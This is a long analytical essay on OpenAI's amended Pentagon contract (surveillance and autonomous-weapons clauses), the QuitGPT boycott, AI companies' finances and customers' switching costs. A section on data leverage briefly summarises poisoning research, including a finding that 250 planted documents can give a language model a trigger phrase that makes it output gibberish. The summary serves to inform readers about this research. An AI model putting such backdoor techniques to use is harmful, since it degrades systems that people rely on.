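"All lawful purposes" means that the Pentagon may use the models for anything the law allows unless another clause forbids it. For example, it can plan operations against foreign forces or analyze foreign intelligence. Farrant reported that QuitGPT accused OpenAI of accepting "any lawful purpose," including killer robots and mass surveillance. OpenAI did accept that general permission, but QuitGPT left out the limits that came with it. The main dispute was whether those limits would stop anything the law did not already forbid.

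The original surveillance limit was weak because monitoring could count as "constrained" under almost any rule on how analysts handle private information. The clause also covered only private information, so it was unclear whether it applied to data that anyone can buy. Data brokers sell location records collected by phone apps. A government agency can buy these records without a warrant, and a language model could help it search them for one person's movements. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026), the first version would have left purchased location, web browsing and financial data available.

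The amendment closed much of this gap. Under the new wording, nobody may "intentionally" use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon understands this to rule out deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal information. This matters because the Pentagon buys such data. OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, had told an X user that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyze it at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cited a declassified government report that contradicts her. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, told The Intercept that the Pentagon had bought and analyzed Americans' location and browsing data for years.

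### What critics and OpenAI think the wording means

Critics objected most to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate." When an intelligence agency collects foreigners' messages, it also picks up messages from Americans who write to them. The government calls this incidental collection and considers it legal. An agency could argue that it was targeting the foreigners and never surveilled the Americans intentionally. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word was a "get out of jail free card."

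The new clause also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws." OpenAI can read this phrase as a promise to obey the law in addition to the ban on surveillance, but a government lawyer could read the clause as banning only surveillance that is already illegal, which would place no new limits on the Pentagon.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word "surveillance" to compiling dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases, which many people fear AI will make easy. Carson was not a neutral observer, because he co-founded Public First, which receives some of its money from Anthropic. But the published clauses do not define surveillance, tracking or monitoring.

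The NSA exclusion is even harder to assess. The two clauses OpenAI quoted do not contain it, and OpenAI described it as something the Pentagon had affirmed. Altman wrote that serving agencies like the NSA would require a "follow-on modification" of the contract, while OpenAI wrote of "a new agreement" on its page. Carson did not believe the contract contained the exclusion.

OpenAI argues that its protection does not depend on wording alone. The Pentagon can reach the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software and can update it. Employees with security clearances work with the government, and OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. These are useful safeguards, especially the software, because the company can train or filter a model to refuse a task without winning an argument about the meaning of "deliberate." (In Anthropic's case, the appeals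 court treated a similar power to shape what a model refuses as a reason to distrust the supplier.)

However, the software receives individual requests, which may not reveal their purpose. A request to summarize a thousand location records could be part of a legitimate investigation or a search for protesters. On March 3, Altman told employees that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology.

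Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said only releasing the contract could clear up these questions. He thought OpenAI and the Pentagon might understand it differently. The company had released only excerpts, and Mulligan wrote that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language." QuitGPT wanted proof that the limits were being kept. OpenAI says its own staff can verify this, but nobody outside the company and the government can.

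### Autonomous weapons

The March amendment did not address autonomous weapons. Under the contract, the system will not independently direct them "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." If no law or policy requires human control, this restriction does not apply. The policy it relies on, Directive 3000.09, sets rules for developing and using autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

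OpenAI nevertheless says that it has ruled out fully autonomous weapons, mainly because it provides its models only through the cloud. It argues that such a weapon would need a model running on the device itself. Cloud-only access does make these weapons less practical, because a drone may lose its connection in battle. But a weapon that stays connected could still receive instructions from a model in a data center.

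The company also says that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today," so that Hegseth could not loosen the limits by rewriting a policy. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the January 2023 version of the directive in a sentence about testing weapons, but the sentence about human control refers to law and policy without a date.

QuitGPT made the simpler demand that OpenAI refuse to let anyone use its AI for lethal autonomous weapons, whatever the law permitted. OpenAI could meet this demand on paper by deleting the condition about law and policy, but it would then be asking for much the same limit that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for keeping.

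### Why OpenAI amended the contract

The speed of the amendment narrows down the possible causes, since anything that happened after March 2 came too late.

| Date | Event | Possible influence on the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| February 26–27 | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI and Google employees sign a letter supporting its limits | Gave people a standard for judging OpenAI's deal |
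| February 28–March 1 | Uninstalls of ChatGPT jump, and employees and outside critics question the published terms | Early enough to matter |
| March 2 | Altman tells staff about the amendment | |
| March 3 | QuitGPT protests at OpenAI's headquarters | Too late, though the organizers had already announced it |
| March 7 | Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigns over the deal | Too late |
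| March 8 | The Intercept publishes criticism from Wyden, Carson and Rozenshtein | Too late |

Anthropic's refusal probably led far more people to study the wording of OpenAI's military contract than otherwise would have. The refusal had made mass surveillance and autonomous weapons the two issues on which people compared the companies, and OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's limits on both. People could therefore ask why the Pentagon had accepted limits from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic.

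The employees' letter began circulating before OpenAI announced its agreement, and almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees had signed it, according to the conservative news site Townhall. It shows that some of OpenAI's staff cared about these limits, but not that they were reacting to the contract. Comments by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, are better evidence of such a reaction. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* quotes him as saying it had become clear over the weekend that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered," especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. He thought the new language addressed this, but added that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

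The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* attributes the change to both employees' questions and users who canceled their accounts and moved to Claude. Uninstalls jumped on the Saturday and Altman announced the change on the Monday, which fits customer pressure and the other explanations equally well. By Monday OpenAI had lost very little revenue, and its daily users in the United States were down only about 2 percent from the week before. If customers influenced the decision, it was by showing how quickly anger was spreading, and executives may have feared that the losses would grow.

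According to Axios, Altman approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, to rework the contract after widespread criticism that it still allowed mass domestic surveillance. Altman wrote to employees that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the deal on Friday. The company had been trying to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI industry, he wrote, but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy." He was admitting that OpenAI was worried about its reputation. Like Kalanick's 2017 message to Uber's staff, the message went to employees first, so its tone is weak evidence of how much Altman feared losing customers.

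OpenAI's amendment fixed a gap that critics had found in the contract's surveillance terms, the treatment of purchased data. OpenAI did not cancel the contract, as many protesters wanted, or change the clause on weapons. This suggests that people who had read the contract closely, including OpenAI's own researchers, decided what changed, and that the public reaction made the change urgent.

The Pentagon's willingness to accept the added language also helped. An official told Axios that the language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place." If the Pentagon thought it was giving up nothing it planned to do, OpenAI could calm its critics without risking the contract. When Axios published its report, the two sides had not formally signed the new language.

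QuitGPT was at most partly responsible for this result. Its organizers helped publicize the deal, but they began making demands about military uses only after OpenAI had signed it. When the boycott began, OpenAI had no agreement to run its models on the military's classified networks. A month later it had one, with somewhat better limits than it had first accepted.

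## How exposed AI companies are to their customers

OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract before the boycott had cost it much money. How much a larger boycott could hurt an AI company depends on where its money comes from and how easily its customers can leave. Google could lose every paying Gemini user and still profit from advertising, while OpenAI loses billions of dollars a quarter and has to keep persuading investors that it will grow.

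### Where the money comes from

Anthropic has published the most detail about its finances. On October 26 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit before selling shares to the US public. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. All of that revenue came from subscriptions and metered use, where customers pay for the amount of work the model does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put third-quarter revenue alone at $16.8 billion.

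The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses provided 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. If that is right, a boycott that drove away a tenth of Claude's individual subscribers would cost the company about 2 percent of its revenue. Scott Galloway thought losing that share of revenue would be enough for OpenAI to notice.

OpenAI's filing is still confidential, as Fortune (2026) reported in June, so its figures come from leaks and announcements. Its audited accounts for 2025, made public by the journalist Ed Zitron, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The $50 billion in annualized revenue for November 2026 is partly a forecast. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI adds up its active subscriptions and projects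 a year of metered use from recent data.

OpenAI has not published how much of the $50 billion comes from consumers and how much from businesses. If each of its 100 million paid plans cost $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, a little under half. This is a rough estimate, because many people pay only $8 and some pay far more than $20. In August 金融界 credited OpenAI's growth partly to its programming tools, along with subscriptions and a new advertising business.

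Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $403 billion in revenue in 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from advertising. It does not report what Gemini earns. xAI, which makes Grok, belongs to SpaceX, whose AI business also includes X and computer leasing. Anthropic rents some of those computers for $1.25 billion a month. If it paid that rate throughout the third quarter, it provided about half of the AI business's $7.6 billion in revenue. xAI may therefore depend more on rent from Anthropic, a competitor, than on Grok's users.

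| Company | Subscriptions and business sales | Advertising | 2025 Pentagon agreement | Outside investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most of about $50 billion a year | Target of $2.5 billion for 2026 | Up to $200 million | $122 billion round in March 2026 |
| Anthropic | $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | None | Up to $200 million, before the 2026 ban | $141 billion raised by June, then $81.3 billion in its share sale |
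| Google (Alphabet) | $59 billion from its cloud division and $48 billion from subscriptions, platforms and devices in 2025 | $295 billion in 2025 | Up to $200 million | Plan to raise $80 billion for AI |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Part of $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Part of the same $7.6 billion, through X | Up to $200 million | $75 billion in SpaceX's share sale |

Government contracts are the smallest source of money for OpenAI and Anthropic. A $200 million contract spread over two years brings in $100 million a year, or 0.2 percent of OpenAI's current annualized revenue. In 2025 all four companies offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar or less per agency, so they wanted something other than the fee. Federal work gives a company experience with large, demanding users and reassures other buyers that its product is safe.

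### Who finances and controls the companies

OpenAI is the most dependent of the four on new investment. Landymore reported that the company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, or nearly $150 million a day. It was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. These difficulties should make it more sensitive to lost customers than it was in March, when it was completing a record round.

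The reported causes, however, have little to do with politics. Sources blamed the flat revenue on the disappointing debut of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model, and the headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also links the two. Earlier in the year, OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets after losing programmers and business customers to Anthropic, according to PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026). Buyers looking for a better product have so far hurt OpenAI more than people who object to its politics. A boycott may still do more damage during a slowdown, since investors are already looking for signs of decline. But about 4.2 million people would now have to cancel $20 plans to reduce OpenAI's revenue by 2 percent.

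OpenAI's investors also have reasons to support it that have little to do with subscribers. Amazon committed $50 billion to the $122 billion round, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Outlook Business. These three commitments make up 90 percent of the total. Amazon rents computers to OpenAI and Nvidia makes the chips inside many of them, so both earn back some of their investment as sales.

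Anthropic needs new money much less, so a boycott of Claude would have to be enormous to force it to seek outside funding. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It then raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest initial share sale in history, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported.

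Angry shareholders could not easily force any of the four companies to concede either. Anthropic gave its seven founders a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Alphabet's founders hold a majority of its votes, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. OpenAI's directors answer to a nonprofit foundation that appoints them.

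Share prices matter to employees even where shareholders have little power. Rijo reported that Anthropic's stock-based pay came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 for about 5,300 people, an average of roughly $415,000 each in six months. A boycott that lowered the share price would reduce the pay of employees, the group that seems to have had the most influence over executives at Uber and OpenAI. But employees with that much at stake may also prefer that a political dispute end quietly.

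People who switch chatbots may not be taking much money away from the largest technology companies. Google and Amazon own parts of Anthropic and resell its models, and Amazon has also invested in OpenAI. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which also sells access to Claude. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude takes revenue from OpenAI, but Amazon can profit from either choice. This is a problem for people who joined the boycott because they object to Big Tech's closeness to Trump, though not for a boycott aimed only at Greg Brockman's donations.

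### What companies tell investors about boycotts

A company selling shares must tell investors about risks to its business, so Uber named DeleteUber in its 2019 prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its filing for such risks. Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

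Uber worried that customers would leave because it seemed too close to a president, whereas Anthropic worries that they will leave because the government dislikes it. Anthropic's IPO filing also mentions possible "political backlash" over its views on AI safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic told investors it had no plans to change its behavior, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026).

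Public anger at AI is a separate danger. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported in August that Anthropic would list the backlash against AI and data centers as a key risk. SpaceX had not focused on public sentiment in its own prospectus, although AI was arguably the main source of its expected revenue.

The risk factors in a prospectus are weak evidence of what executives fear, because lawyers include anything that might lead to a lawsuit. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that companies routinely warn about changes in government policy. Anthropic's warning deserves more weight than most, since more than a hundred business customers had already contacted the company with such worries.

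Businesses may decide that AI costs too much. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an early Anthropic investor called companies' growing awareness of their spending on Claude a risk worth watching. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40 percent reported savings from AI of less than 10 percent. If businesses cut their spending, even without an organized campaign, it could cost Anthropic far more than a consumer protest.

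### Leaving a chatbot, a car or a social network

A ChatGPT user can open Claude or Gemini and get a free answer within a minute. Many people don't have to learn a new product, because one in five chatbot users already had more than one app when the boycott began.

People who leave ChatGPT mainly lose their history with it. ChatGPT stores facts about its users, such as a job or a food allergy, and uses them in later answers. Claude's import tool supplies a prompt to paste into ChatGPT, which then lists the facts it has stored, and the user pastes that list into Claude. This moves the facts but not the conversations they came from. OpenAI lets people download their conversations, but a file of old chats is much less useful than a history they can search and continue.

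Quitting ChatGPT is harder at work. An employee cannot cancel a license the employer pays for, and may need ChatGPT to open shared projects or search the company's files. OpenAI's models also run inside other companies' products, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Word and Excel, so a person who has deleted ChatGPT can still use an OpenAI model at work without knowing it.

| Product | What a person gives up by leaving | What the company loses | How hard it is to return |
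|---|---|---|---|
| Paid chatbot | Saved history and familiar habits | A monthly fee, starting with the next bill | Easy |
| Workplace chatbot | Access to tools that colleagues still use | Nothing, unless the employer buys fewer licenses | The employer decides |
| Tesla | Time and often thousands of dollars in a resale | Perhaps the owner's next purchase, years later | Expensive |
| X | Contact with people who stay | Advertising income and posts that attract others | Easy, with many contacts still there |

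Teslas and chatbots differ most in how often customers decide whether to pay. A driver angry at Musk in March 2025 might not have needed a new car until 2028, when the anger may have passed. ChatGPT subscribers decide every month whether to renew, so their anger can reduce OpenAI's revenue within weeks. They can also switch to Claude without losing touch with friends who still use ChatGPT, whereas people who leave X lose touch with those who stay.

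People who cancel a chatbot subscription can come back as quickly as they left, for a discount or a better model. Someone who has sold a Tesla and bought another car has made a choice that will last for years without further effort. People boycotting a chatbot have to make that choice again each time a company releases something new, which AI companies do every few weeks. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, found that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old, which suggests that customers move quickly to whatever works best.

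### What a free user is worth

A free user's departure saves OpenAI computing costs, but it can also reduce the company's income. In direct financial terms, a free user's yearly value to the company is

advertising income + expected income from a later subscription − cost of computing.

Advertising income is small so far. OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from advertisements in 2026, or about $2.30 for each of the roughly 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT each week without paying. If one in a hundred of them later buys a $20-a-month plan and keeps it for a year, that adds an average of $2.40 per person. If each asks ten questions a day and an answer costs OpenAI a tenth of a cent, computing costs $3.65 per person a year. On these assumptions, the average free user is worth about $1 to the company.

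OpenAI has not published the real costs, and the result depends heavily on them. If an answer costs two-tenths of a cent, OpenAI loses about $2.60 a year on the same user and would save money if that person left. People who send long documents or generate many images could cost much more.

Free users also have value that this sum leaves out. OpenAI can train on their conversations, investors have treated their numbers as a sign of future income, and people who like ChatGPT at home may ask for it at work. Facebook shows why investors are patient with free users. In the last quarter of 2023, it earned about $68 from the average user in the United States and Canada, or about $23 a month, nearly all from advertising. If OpenAI earned that much from each free American user, losing one would cost it more than losing a $20-a-month subscriber does now.

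OpenAI seems to be giving less weight to user growth for now. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report in December that the company wanted employees to look for ways to raise revenue soon instead of expanding its user base. That makes paid cancellations more important to OpenAI and the loss of free users less important. This could change after a stock market listing. The personal finance site Money expects investors to question whether OpenAI earns enough from its free service. The more advertising OpenAI shows free users, the more revenue it loses when they leave.

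If OpenAI's advertising business grew, campaigners could also put pressure on its advertisers, as they did with Facebook's in 2020, although advertising agencies can no longer agree on common political standards for where ads appear. Anthropic has avoided this risk by selling no advertising.

### Withholding data

Free users can also deprive OpenAI of their conversations, which was Rutger Bregman's reason for urging them to leave. Researchers use the term data leverage for people's power to influence a company by changing or withholding the data its systems learn from. *Data Leverage* (2021), by Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and colleagues, describes three ways to use this power. People can stop supplying data (a data strike), supply misleading data (data poisoning), or give their data to a competitor (conscious data contribution).

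Vincent, Hecht and Shilad Sen had simulated the first of these in *"Data Strikes"* (2019). They used movie ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation website, including a set of a million ratings by about 6,000 people. They deleted some users' ratings, trained a recommendation system on the rest and measured how well it predicted people's tastes. Small strikes did little damage because the system could learn much the same patterns from everyone else, but large strikes did more. When the strikers had something in common, such as a favorite genre, the recommendations got worse mainly for people who resembled them.

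Giving data to a rival worked better. In *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* (2021), Vincent and Hecht simulated users of a large company giving their data to a small competitor that starts with none. They tested recommendation systems and classifiers, which sort items into categories, such as toxic and acceptable comments. In some cases, when 20 percent of users took part, the competitor got 80 percent of the way to the large company's best performance.

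The same result explains why data strikes are weak. If a system can learn most of what it needs from the first 20 percent of the data, the rest adds little, so losing a fifth of its users' data may barely make the system worse. The strikers' data is worth much more to a new competitor than to the company they left.

People who switched from ChatGPT to Claude in March may have made this kind of contribution without meaning to, because OpenAI and Anthropic can both train on consumers' conversations unless the consumer opts out. But the simulations probably overstate how much the switch helped Claude. Anthropic was already established and had data of its own, and both companies train their models mostly on other material, such as websites, books and computer code.

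Later research on language models supports the same conclusion. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when website owners refuse to let AI companies collect their pages. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), some on all the pages and some without those whose owners had refused. Both kinds did about equally well on general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers made the models worse in specialized fields such as biomedicine. Withholding data therefore works best for people who have something a company can't get elsewhere, which gives a publisher of medical journals more leverage than someone who asks ChatGPT for dinner recipes.

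The test used web pages and small models, so it is only indirect evidence about conversations with a commercial chatbot. Conversations may matter more for teaching a model how to respond than for teaching it facts, because they show which answers people reject and what they ask next. A company may have few other ways to learn that. Even so, OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users to learn from, and four million boycotters would be well under 1 percent of them.

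Small groups can have a large effect if they coordinate the content of their data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a language model that sorted freelancers' résumés by skill. In more than 2,000 training runs, a small share of freelancers altered their résumés in the same way, and the model learned to treat the alteration as a signal. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that as few as 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. A model with 13 billion parameters was no harder to manipulate than one with 600 million.

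Neither method suits a consumer boycott. Campaigners could not easily know which conversations OpenAI uses for training, and the company could filter out thousands of similar messages. Deliberately damaging a model, which QuitGPT has not asked anyone to do, could also harm people who rely on it and might be illegal.

People can also keep using ChatGPT but choose a setting that stops OpenAI from training on their future chats, though this does not remove anything from models the company has already trained. A free user who opts out and never looks at an advertisement may cost OpenAI more by staying than by leaving. But OpenAI would still count that person among its weekly users, and nobody outside the company would see the protest.

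### Universities and other large buyers

An AI company can lose far more revenue when one business or university cancels than when one consumer does. According to PitchBook, over 1,000 Anthropic customers were paying more than $1 million a year. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October, 11,900 customers were above $100,000. Nearly 4,200 people paying $20 a month would have to cancel to match the loss of one customer paying $1 million a year.

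The University of Edinburgh petition, with 500 signatures against a contract worth more than $1 million a year, shows that a small number of people can threaten more revenue by opposing an institution's contract than by cancelling their own subscriptions.

| Action by 500 people | Annual revenue OpenAI would lose |
|---|---|
| 500 ordinary users quit, of whom 5 percent were paying $20 a month | $6,000 |
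| 500 subscribers cancel $20 plans | $120,000 |
| 500 people persuade the university to end its contract | More than $1 million |

The cancellation sought in the last row requires the university's agreement, whereas individual subscribers can cancel on their own. The organizers did not claim that Edinburgh had canceled anything when they described the petition in May. Its 500 signatures equal about 1 percent of the student body, and administrators also have to consider the people who want to keep the service.

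Still, petitioning a university avoids much of the collective action problem that weakens consumer boycotts. A signer gives up nothing unless the petition succeeds, and if it does, everyone at the university stops using the product together. The university's leaders are also easier to reach than OpenAI's. They meet students and staff regularly and have to work with them afterward. Edinburgh gave way to such pressure in 2018, when it announced after years of student campaigning that it would sell its remaining fossil fuel investments.

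Campaigners would have to end about 1,000 contracts the size of Edinburgh's to take away 2 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Universities also tend to pay little per person. In 2025 California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million over 18 months for more than 500,000 students and staff, or around $22 a person per year. Losing such a contract could hurt OpenAI more in the future, because students who learn to use ChatGPT may pay for it themselves after they graduate. If a well-known university publicly refused one, it would also attract the kind of news coverage that Brayden King found made companies more likely to concede.

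Large buyers are not necessarily tied to a supplier for long. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said Anthropic's business revenue looked "repeatable but not necessarily contractual." A customer that pays by use can shift work from one model to another without waiting for a contract to end. The University of Edinburgh is fairly well placed to do this because it gives staff and students access to language models through its own platform, ELM, which has offered open models as well as OpenAI's. But where staff have built a supplier's model into many systems, switching means retesting all of them and repeating security reviews.

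Most businesses will also be reluctant to drop a supplier over its executives' politics. A company that publicly left OpenAI over donations to Trump could attract the administration's attention, and its own customers may be politically divided. A Scottish university has less to fear from Washington, though one with American research grants might hesitate too. Campaigners may therefore do better to start with institutions outside the United States and those whose members already agree with them.

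Cost may give them allies inside those institutions. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that AI companies still subsidize some of their customers' use and predicts that stock market investors will push them to charge more. A finance director already questioning a million-dollar bill will be more willing to listen to a petition, especially in the months before the contract's renewal date.
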